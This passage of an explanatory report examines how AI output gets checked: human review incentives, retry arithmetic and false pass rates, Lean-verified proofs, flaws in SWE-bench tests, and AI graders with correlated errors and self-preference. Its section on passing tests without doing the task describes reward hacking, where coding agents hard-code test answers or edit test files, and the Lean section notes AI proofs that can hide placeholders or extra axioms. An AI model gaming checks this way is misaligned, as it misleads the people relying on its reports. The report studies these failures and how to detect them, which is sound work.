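- A somewhat faster employee with modest checking skill is right on the edge between working by hand and using the AI with checks. A tiny improvement in that skill tips the employee into using the AI for everything. The employee then catches only about 22% of its errors, and the success rate drops from 75% to 71%.

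A better AI can also make the employer worse off. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, some fairly fast employees who are poor at checking stop working by hand and use its output unchecked, so their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. In Lijo's model, a better AI left the quality of the finished work unchanged, but everyone there was already using the AI and checking it sensibly, so no one switched from working by hand.

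Everyone in these examples is careful and judges the AI correctly, so any psychological reasons for weak checking would add to the losses. If employees overestimate the AI, more of them hand over work that they should have done themselves. The abrupt switches are less robust than the gains and losses in quality, which remain when Huang and colleagues add a small cost that grows with reliance on the AI. With that cost, some employees hand over only part of their work.

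This model is based on very little data. Huang and colleagues fit it to one clinician reading chest X-rays. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts' labels for all 14 conditions. The clinician was right on 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone was right on 36.8%. From these figures, they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But there were only 38 cases, so the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case. They present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

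If the model is roughly right, an employer who can observe checking should reward it directly. In the worked example, even a modest reward for checking leads more employees to check, and fewer employees' work gets worse with AI. Paying employees more for successful work also gives some of them a reason to check, but the employer keeps less of the gain from each success, and for some employees the extra pay costs the employer more than the change in behaviour is worth.

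## Automatic checks and repeated attempts

An employee who bears only a tenth of the loss from an error may have good reason to skip checking. Automatic checks largely avoid this problem because they take people almost no time to run. They also make it practical to discard most of an AI system's work. The system can produce a hundred candidate answers to one problem, an automatic check can reject 99, and a person only has to look at the remaining one.

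How much that answer is worth depends on what the machine checked.

| Automatic check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The code is well formed | Whether it does the right thing |
| Test suite | The program gave the right results on the tested inputs | All other inputs |
| Simulator | The design works in the simulated world | Anything the simulation leaves out |
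| Scored objective, such as running time | This attempt scored better than the others | Luck, and whether the score measures the real goal |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what its author meant |

Luck matters more as the number of attempts grows, because the best of many noisy scores is often a lucky one. Researchers at METR therefore validated the results again when agents optimised NanoGPT, code for training a small language model.

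### How success grows with attempts

A weak model can solve many problems if it gets enough attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from open-source software, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt.

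Retrying could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the set for \$10.80 in total, while a single attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for \$39.

Coverage often kept rising up to 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues approximate it as exp(*ak*^*b*), where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are fitted to the data. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. But the Pythia models, which were trained on less code, solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts.

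Repeated attempts help only if something can pick out a correct one. On a set of maths word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose one answer per problem without an answer key, either by taking the most common answer or by using a second model to score the attempts. Over the same increase in attempts, the success rate of the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting can't find a correct answer that appears once in a hundred attempts, and the scoring model wasn't good enough to find it either.

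By 2026, AI developers were having their models attempt unsolved research problems. OpenAI announced a batch of results on October 6 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the batch covers 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model, and that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems.

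Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost \$100 to \$1,000 in computing. If failures cost as much as successes, a full solution cost about 17 times that, or \$1,700 to \$17,000. That is still cheap for an open research problem, if mathematicians don't have to read thousands of failed proofs to find the good ones.

### Why attempts fail together

With five attempts per problem, DeepSeek solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite. If each attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of success, it would have solved 58%, a rate it didn't quite reach even with 250 attempts. Attempts by the same model share its gaps in knowledge and its misreadings of the task, so when the first attempt at a problem fails, the second will often fail too.

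Repeated attempts help less when failures are concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, one attempt per task succeeds half the time overall, the same rate as if every task were a coin toss. With six attempts per task, at least one would succeed on 98% of tasks if all were coin tosses, but on only 66% with METR's three groups. Further attempts could raise that to at most 67%.

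A failure therefore lowers the chance that the next attempt will succeed. In this example, the chance of success is 50% at first, 17% after one failure and 10% after two. On GDPval, an attempt was worth an expert's review only if its chance of success was above about 28%. If office tasks split into the same three groups, even a second attempt would not be worth reviewing. But if a machine reviewed the attempts, each one would take only the model's 4.5 minutes of running time, and it would be worth making up to six.

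The limit of 67% is probably too low. METR runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs more than half the time. With a hundred attempts, agents would probably succeed at some of the tasks that "always" failed. If tasks vary widely in difficulty, that would also explain why coverage in Brown and colleagues' experiments rose so slowly but for so long.

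Each of their attempts started from the same prompt, with no information from previous ones. They expect better results from showing the model its earlier attempts and the error messages, as coding agents now routinely do. This should help most when the failure was a fixable mistake, but it won't help much if the model lacks an idea that the problem needs.

### How many accepted answers are right

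The hypothetical system that was right one time in twenty could compete with a flawless one only because its check never passed a wrong answer. Real checks do. Let *w* be the system's reliability, *s* the rate at which correct outputs pass the check, and *f* the *false pass rate*, the rate at which wrong outputs pass. Out of all outputs, a share *ws* are correct and pass, and a share (1 − *w*)*f* are wrong and pass. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

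*ws* / (*ws* + (1 − *w*)*f*).

Of 1,000 outputs from the system that is right 5% of the time, about 50 are correct and 950 are wrong. A check that passes every correct output and has a false pass rate of 5% also accepts about 48 of the wrong ones, so almost half of what it accepts is wrong. If the false pass rate is 0.5%, the check accepts only about five wrong outputs, and 91% of what it accepts is right.

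| Reliability | Accepted outputs that are right, *f* = 5% | Accepted outputs that are right, *f* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 51% | 91% |
| 1% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 17% |

A check that works well for a good model can be nearly useless for a bad one. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *s*/*f*, where *s* is the share of correct outputs that pass and *f* is the share of wrong outputs that pass. A check that passes all correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 20. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, they rise only to 1 to 50, so most outputs that pass are still wrong.

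Checks that reject correct work do less damage. They mostly make more attempts necessary, although they also lower *s* and therefore the share of accepted outputs that are right. Such checks are common, at least in benchmarks. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 programming-contest problems had tests that failed supposedly correct solutions, and that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code.

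The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so retrying can't make an accepted answer to a given task more trustworthy. Across a mixture of tasks, retrying makes accepted answers less trustworthy on average, because the system gets the easy tasks right early and the later attempts go to tasks it can't do. The next table uses the three equal groups of tasks above and a false pass rate of 5%, and assumes the system retries until an answer passes or the attempts run out.

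| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a right answer accepted | Tasks with a wrong answer accepted | Tasks with nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 62% | 6% | 32% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| No limit | 65% | 35% | 0% |

Going from three attempts to ten adds about three right answers and about nine wrong ones per hundred tasks. Beyond ten attempts, almost all the additional answers that pass the automatic check are wrong.

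In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write solutions to short programming exercises until one passed the exercise's standard tests, then ran the accepted solutions through a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models wrote more solutions that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their accepted solutions were wrong.

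They also calculated the best number of attempts, assuming computing power was free. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, that number was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. If the harm was great enough, it was zero. In general, if a false pass does *c* times as much harm as a correct answer does good, accepting an output is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 80% for a *c* of 4.

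The models in this study are old and the exercises are simple, so the stopping points may not carry over to current agents. The stopping points also varied a lot within the study. False passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only slowly for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. The ceiling, however, follows from arithmetic and applies to any check that sometimes passes wrong answers.

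It also casts some doubt on the 56% from SWE-bench Lite. There the same tests were used to choose the winning attempt and to grade it, so any false passes count as successes. Most teams also don't have tests for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. They would have to write them or let a model do it, and Stroebl and colleagues expect model-written tests to introduce errors of their own.

### Passing the test without doing the task

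*f* depends on what the model is trying to do as well as on the check. A coding agent that can see the tests may write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results, or it may change the test files if it has access to them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Reinforcement learning can encourage it, because training rewards whatever passes. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained against imperfect checks may learn to exploit them.

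When reliability is low, even a little gaming makes accepted outputs much less likely to be right. With the better check, which has a false pass rate of 0.5%, 91% of the outputs accepted from the system that is right 5% of the time are right. If 2% of the wrong attempts also pass by gaming the test, that share falls to 68%. Retrying makes this worse on tasks that the model can't do. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing by gaming the test, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one such pass.

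METR's procedure illustrates how much work it takes to keep automatic scores accurate. After automatic scoring, METR searches the runs for reward hacks, using keywords, language models and manual inspection. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. The roughly 1,000 runs for a new model could in theory take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of these reviews and partly because tasks and equipment break.

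A team can make tests harder to game by hiding some of them, so the agent can't copy their expected answers, and by preventing the agent from editing any of them. These measures don't help with honest mistakes on inputs that no test covers.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics is the best case for automatic checking, because a proof checker's false pass rate is close to zero. In Lean, the most prominent language for machine-checked proofs, every argument is broken into steps small enough for a program called the kernel to check mechanically. When the false pass rate *f* is zero, the formula gives 100% for any reliability above zero. A proof that passes is valid even if the model failed thousands of times before producing it.

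In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments, so at a typical time they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. The result also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions and Kakeya in three.

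OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a complete Lean version the next day, according to 杨 (2026) in the Chinese news site DoNews's article *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. For comparison, in 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument needed repairs, grew to more than 500 pages, and was formally verified only in November 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports.

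The biggest change has been in the work needed to translate ordinary proofs into Lean, which used to take experts years. In May 2026, Meta's attempt to translate 26 textbooks with AI was still full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that it had worked. By November, Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 of the published papers.

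When a proof has no formal version, people have to check it. In February, OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the correctness of these attempts as hard to establish without expert review. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results in the October 6 release, while Quanta Magazine says about a third. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and had repaired 14 within four days, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

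### What people still have to check

Lean can show that a formal statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one. A small mistake in translation can make a famous conjecture trivial. For example, if a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

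Reading a statement is much less work than reading a proof. One result in that release, on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, has a 199-page paper but a formal statement of only nine lines, which uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's mathematical library. For another OpenAI release, of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a person checking the translation reads twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The reader also has to check any unfamiliar definitions that the statements use, which can take much longer when the proof introduces new ones.

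The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends extra precautions for proofs by AI. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones, because a file can look finished while relying on an unproved placeholder, an extra axiom or altered notation. The recommended tool, *comparator*, works as follows:

1. Someone trusted writes a file that contains the statement to prove and all the definitions it needs.
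2. The AI system submits a separate file with the proof.
3. The tool builds the proof in a sandbox, so that code in the submission can't tamper with the check.
4. It confirms that the two statements match exactly, definitions included, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. In its strictest mode, several independently written kernels check the proof.

After these checks, an invalid proof could pass only if there were a flaw in Lean's logic, in the tool or its sandbox, or in every kernel at once. The most likely remaining error is probably that a person wrote down the wrong statement in the first step.

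People can also read too much into a correct statement. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere has the same smooth structure as the sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean checked that at least one counterexample exists. The accompanying papers say there are infinitely many, but the formal theorem doesn't cover that, so mathematicians still have to examine the argument for it.

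A correct proof may also leave its readers without an understanding of why the result is true. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Along with local smoothing, that announcement included a Lean-checked disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are, and a physics result on the mathematical existence of the theory of the strong nuclear force. 杨 says that a Nobel laureate and other experts are reviewing the physics result by hand.

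## What software tests miss

A theorem stated in Lean covers every case. Most software has no such statement of what it should do, so developers test it on examples. Tests miss faults on inputs that nobody tried, and they can't reveal faults that don't affect the program's results.

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified grades coding agents with tests of this kind. It contains 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. An agent receives the issue and the code from before the developers fixed it, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, unless the fix has broken something else. The agent solves the issue if its *patch*, or set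 of edits, passes both kinds of test.

### How unacceptable code passes

One of the issues concerns how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. That program needs the password as text, but the original test only tried a password that was already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 AI-written patches that passed this test but would fail on a password stored as a number. They had GPT-5 write more tests for the benchmark and ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 19.8% of them, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Of 100 rejected patches that the researchers examined by hand, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but not the unusual ones.

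A patch can also break something elsewhere in the code. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests on patches from three tools and found that, on average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark were wrong. A team can catch errors like these with little effort by running its whole test suite on every change.

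Other faults don't affect the output. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output can't detect the fault. But if a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each warning.

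Code can also work as intended and still be of no use. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes a large number of AI-written changes to Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine. Many are "correct" but solve the wrong problem, or fix a symptom but not its cause. If an agent has misunderstood the request, any tests it writes will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

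Some tests don't check the claim they accompany. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at coding agents' attempts to make software faster. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. Of 30 merged fixes whose speed the study measured, nine either did not make the software significantly faster or made it slower.

### How much of it maintainers would merge

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues. Maintainers are the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31 to estimate how often the tests reject good work.

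The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other or change their minds, so they would have rejected some AI patches however good those were. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%.

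After this correction, the acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the score from the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Working backwards from METR's averages gives roughly this picture of 100 attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests | 42 |
| Passed, but less than 80% of the way to a mergeable change | 24 |
| Passed and at least 80% of the way, but rejected | 11 |
| Passed and accepted | 23 |

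The maintainers would merge about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. The rejection rate for the AI patches is therefore about 60%, or about 40% after adjusting for the human baseline. METR summarizes this as roughly half of test-passing patches not being good enough to merge. There were only 47 human patches, so the 68% could easily be off by ten points, which would also shift the adjusted rate.

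Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't do its job, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes the problems in more detail for a much smaller sample, 15 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for two large projects. METR judged none of them ready to merge. Four had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other quality problems, such as brittle code. Only one of the four got the core function wrong.

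Prejudice against AI probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because METR's maintainers didn't know where a patch came from, although they may sometimes have guessed from its style. Reviewers do seem to trust AI-written code less. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed automatic checks without asking for more explanation. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher.

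The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on these tasks is about 50 minutes if passing the tests counts as success, but about 8 minutes if a maintainer has to accept the patch. Both estimates are rough because the tasks don't vary much in length.

METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually get to revise their work after a review. Some of the rejected patches might have needed only a comment and a second try. The study also can't show whether the gap is growing. The gap seems to widen over time across all five models, but when METR leaves out GPT-5 and keeps only models that led the field on release, the estimated increase falls to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

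Nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers write the grading criteria for each task, including "blockers" that would stop them from merging a patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches are scored by how many of the remaining criteria they meet. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Since no patch can score more than 100%, Opus 5.5 must have passed every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

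That is a good result on tasks that Cognition deliberately made difficult. But the failures include ordinary bugs as well as bad design, so the score doesn't measure how many patches pass the tests but would still be rejected by a maintainer. There is also little outside evidence on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info".

### Tests that reject correct work

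Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. In 59.4% of the problems, the engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working patch fails if its function has a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs. The benchmark describes only one of them but tests for all three.

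OpenAI picked problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which mentions an earlier estimate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended switching to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the 731 public tasks. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. Weak tests probably explain part of this, since human reviewers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes through. Memorization may explain some of the rest.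 On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that models could reproduce some of the original fixes, which helps them guess function names that the task doesn't state.

METR found far fewer false rejections. Its maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found one where the tests had rejected valid work. The sample is small, and a patch that fails an unfair test may have other faults that would lead a maintainer to reject it.

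False rejections are probably less of a problem in everyday work than on benchmarks. A developer who sees that a test failed over a function's name can fix the name in a minute. An agent with access to the tests can do the same, though that access also makes the tests easier to game.

### What tests save the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 patches like the ones in METR's study, 23 of which are worth merging. Without tests, the reviewer has to read all 100 to find those 23. If the tests run first and nothing worth merging fails, the reviewer reads only the 58 that pass, and the share worth merging rises from 23% to about 40%.

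By the formula from the GDPval calculation, reviewing AI work saves time if the review share is below the acceptance rate. With the tests, the agent is therefore worth using if reading a patch takes less than 40% of the time needed to write it, up from 23% without them. But the reviewer still has to read two or three patches for each one that gets merged.

This also affects the example at the start of the report, in which a software team's ten overnight jobs took 22.5 hours of developers' time instead of 40. That total is correct only if all five changes that passed the tests were good. If the developers reject half of them and rewrite those from scratch, the total rises to 32.5 hours.

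Repairing them would be quicker. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that patches that passed the tests needed 26 minutes of fixing on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work took. At that ratio, the ten jobs would take just under 26 hours, so the team would keep most of the saving. But METR calls its estimates very rough, and it based this one on four patches. If the team instead merged everything that passed, it would save 2.5 hours of reading and put two or three unacceptable changes into its product.

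### Better tests need checking too

Stronger tests would leave less for the reviewer to catch, but somebody has to write and check them. Yu and colleagues' method costs only about \$5 for each issue whose tests it strengthens, but it starts from a known correct fix, which a team with an unsolved bug doesn't have. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 issues by hand and had to correct the tests for 53 of them, because those tests wrongly required details of the known fix. Even their Django test is debatable, because the request didn't mention passwords stored as numbers.

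Running new tests on the old code, where they should fail, is a quick safeguard. FrontierCode does this automatically, and it would have exposed the tests in those 17 performance fixes. But a test can pass this check and still accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 issues and ran them on 82,579 patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference fix for 59% of the issues. Only 9% of the issues had tests that did this and also gave the right result on every other patch. That was the best result of any agent, although the benchmark leaves out issues that agents found easy.

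On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of wrong patches but accepted only 50% of correct ones. If half of a team's incoming patches were correct, about 81% of the patches that passed such tests would be correct, but the tests would also reject half of the correct patches.

It isn't always clear which test is right. One of the issues concerns a web server that crashes when its configuration lists several default addresses. The official tests require the addresses in a particular order, and GPT-5.6 Sol's tests require an error if the list is empty, but neither requirement appears in the issue. Someone who knows what the software is for has to decide whether the software should meet either one.

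The effort such decisions take matters less if a test will be used many times. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which makes sense for a benchmark used to grade many models but not for a change that takes four hours to write. In everyday development, existing tests can still check whether old features work, but a new feature needs new tests, and most of the work of writing them is done for the first change they check.

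## AI systems that check other AI systems

A language model can look for faults that no test covers, such as a patch that solves the wrong problem or a memo whose conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. It can also check work much faster than a person, which could raise the 3.6-fold ceiling that human review places on the GDPval speedup. Suppose a second model screens the drafts, takes as long as GPT-5 took to write them, and sends the expert only the most doubtful fifth. The expert's review time then averages 22 minutes per draft instead of 109, and the ceiling rises to about 13-fold. But this works only if the screening model can tell good drafts from bad ones.

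Models do this kind of work in three main ways:

- A *grader* receives a task and one or more finished outputs, sometimes with marking criteria. It returns a score, a ranking or a choice between the outputs.
- A *reviewer* receives a code change or a document, often with the surrounding files and tools for running code or searching the web. It returns a list of problems, which a person or the agent that did the work then has to deal with.
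- A *panel* consists of several models that judge the same output separately. Software combines their verdicts, usually by majority vote.

### Agreement with experts

OpenAI trained a grader for GDPval that compares two deliverables and either picks the better one or calls a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A tie counts as half an agreement with either verdict, so a grader that always called a tie would score at least 50%. The grader's five-point shortfall is about a quarter of the experts' 21-point margin over 50%.

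The grader could not reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because they required internet access. It also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models. The grader is built on GPT-5, so it may favour work like its own. But strong work is also harder to tell apart from a professional's, and the experts agreed less with each other about it.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested reviewers instead of graders. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI agents. Each agent could read the manuscript, supplementary files and code, search the web, and list up to five criticisms with supporting evidence.

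| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were worth acting on. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms each, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine and so probably included more minor points. Kim and colleagues, however, think the limit held the AI reviewers to a stricter standard.

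The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2, for instance, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that CERN keeps internal. The AI reviewers also reported material as missing when it was in the paper. But they read the submitted code, which one scientist admitted to rarely doing because it takes so long.

Different AI reviewers tended to make the same points. Pairs of criticisms of the same paper from two different AI reviewers matched about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for pairs from two human reviewers. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, less than the 61% expected if each had an independent 27% chance of raising any given criticism. Some of this shortfall would occur with human reviewers too, because some flaws are more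 obvious than others.

The same study tested whether models could replace the scientists as judges of the criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with a scientist on whether a criticism was correct 88% of the time, slightly more often than two scientists agreed with each other. But most of the criticisms were correct, so a grader that approved all of them would have agreed with a scientist about as often.

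### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Suppose a generator answers yes-or-no questions and gets 20% of them wrong. A checker with the same error rate answers each question separately, and a firm accepts only the answers they agree on. If their errors were independent, the checker would catch 80% of the generator's mistakes. But if both have learned the same misconception, they will agree on the wrong answer and the firm will accept it.

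The correlation between their errors, *φ* (phi), measures how far this happens. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same questions. When both have error rate *p*, the share of questions that both get wrong is

*p*² + *φp*(1 − *p*).

*SynthAVE* (2026) measured this correlation among 21 AI judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping. The correlation averaged 0.34 between judges from different model families and 0.53 between judges from the same family. The table shows the example with these values.

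| Correlation between errors | Generator's errors that the checker catches | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 94% |
| 0.34 | 53% | 88% |
| 0.53 | 38% | 85% |
| 1 | 0% | 80% |

Without a checker, 80% of the answers would be right. A checker from another model family raises this to 88%, a little over half the improvement expected from the checker's accuracy alone.

Studies of other tasks also find many shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, which are now old. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)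 found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they carry about as much information as

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of a different panel of ten at 3.5.

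When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Some of these errors are debatable, because the right answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. Agreement was still a useful signal, since the panel was wrong on 37% of the items that split it. But in Lijo's worked example, checking was worthwhile until the error rate fell below 0.85%, which is far lower than 9.1%, so a firm with similar costs shouldn't skip human review just because a panel agrees.

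The evidence on whether a panel beats its best member is mixed. The panel in *SynthAVE* did, but Kohli's never meaningfully did, and on the Colombian questions a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% while the best single model scored 90.5%. A firm can find out which judge is best only by testing them on questions with known answers. Without such a test, a panel at least protects the firm from relying solely on a poor judge.

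### Favouring their own answers

Asking a model to check its own work is risky because its errors overlap more with its own than with any other model's. Models also tend to prefer their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them.

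A model that gives the best answers should rank its own first, so a high win rate doesn't prove bias. The researchers instead compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model, had the smallest, at 0.32.

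Hiding the names is evidently not enough to prevent this. Showing the names to the judges slightly reduced the gap, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of questions, and removing the marking criteria made little difference. A model may rate its own style highly, or treat the same facts as important when it judges as when it answers. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their comparison with physicians' judgments, so their results don't yet show how often the preference leads a judge to favour a medically worse answer.

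A model's bias towards its own work matters most when it compares that work with a competitor's, because the bias benefits all of its own attempts equally. The judges also favoured longer answers, which could affect the choice between two attempts by the same model. On average, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher.

### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

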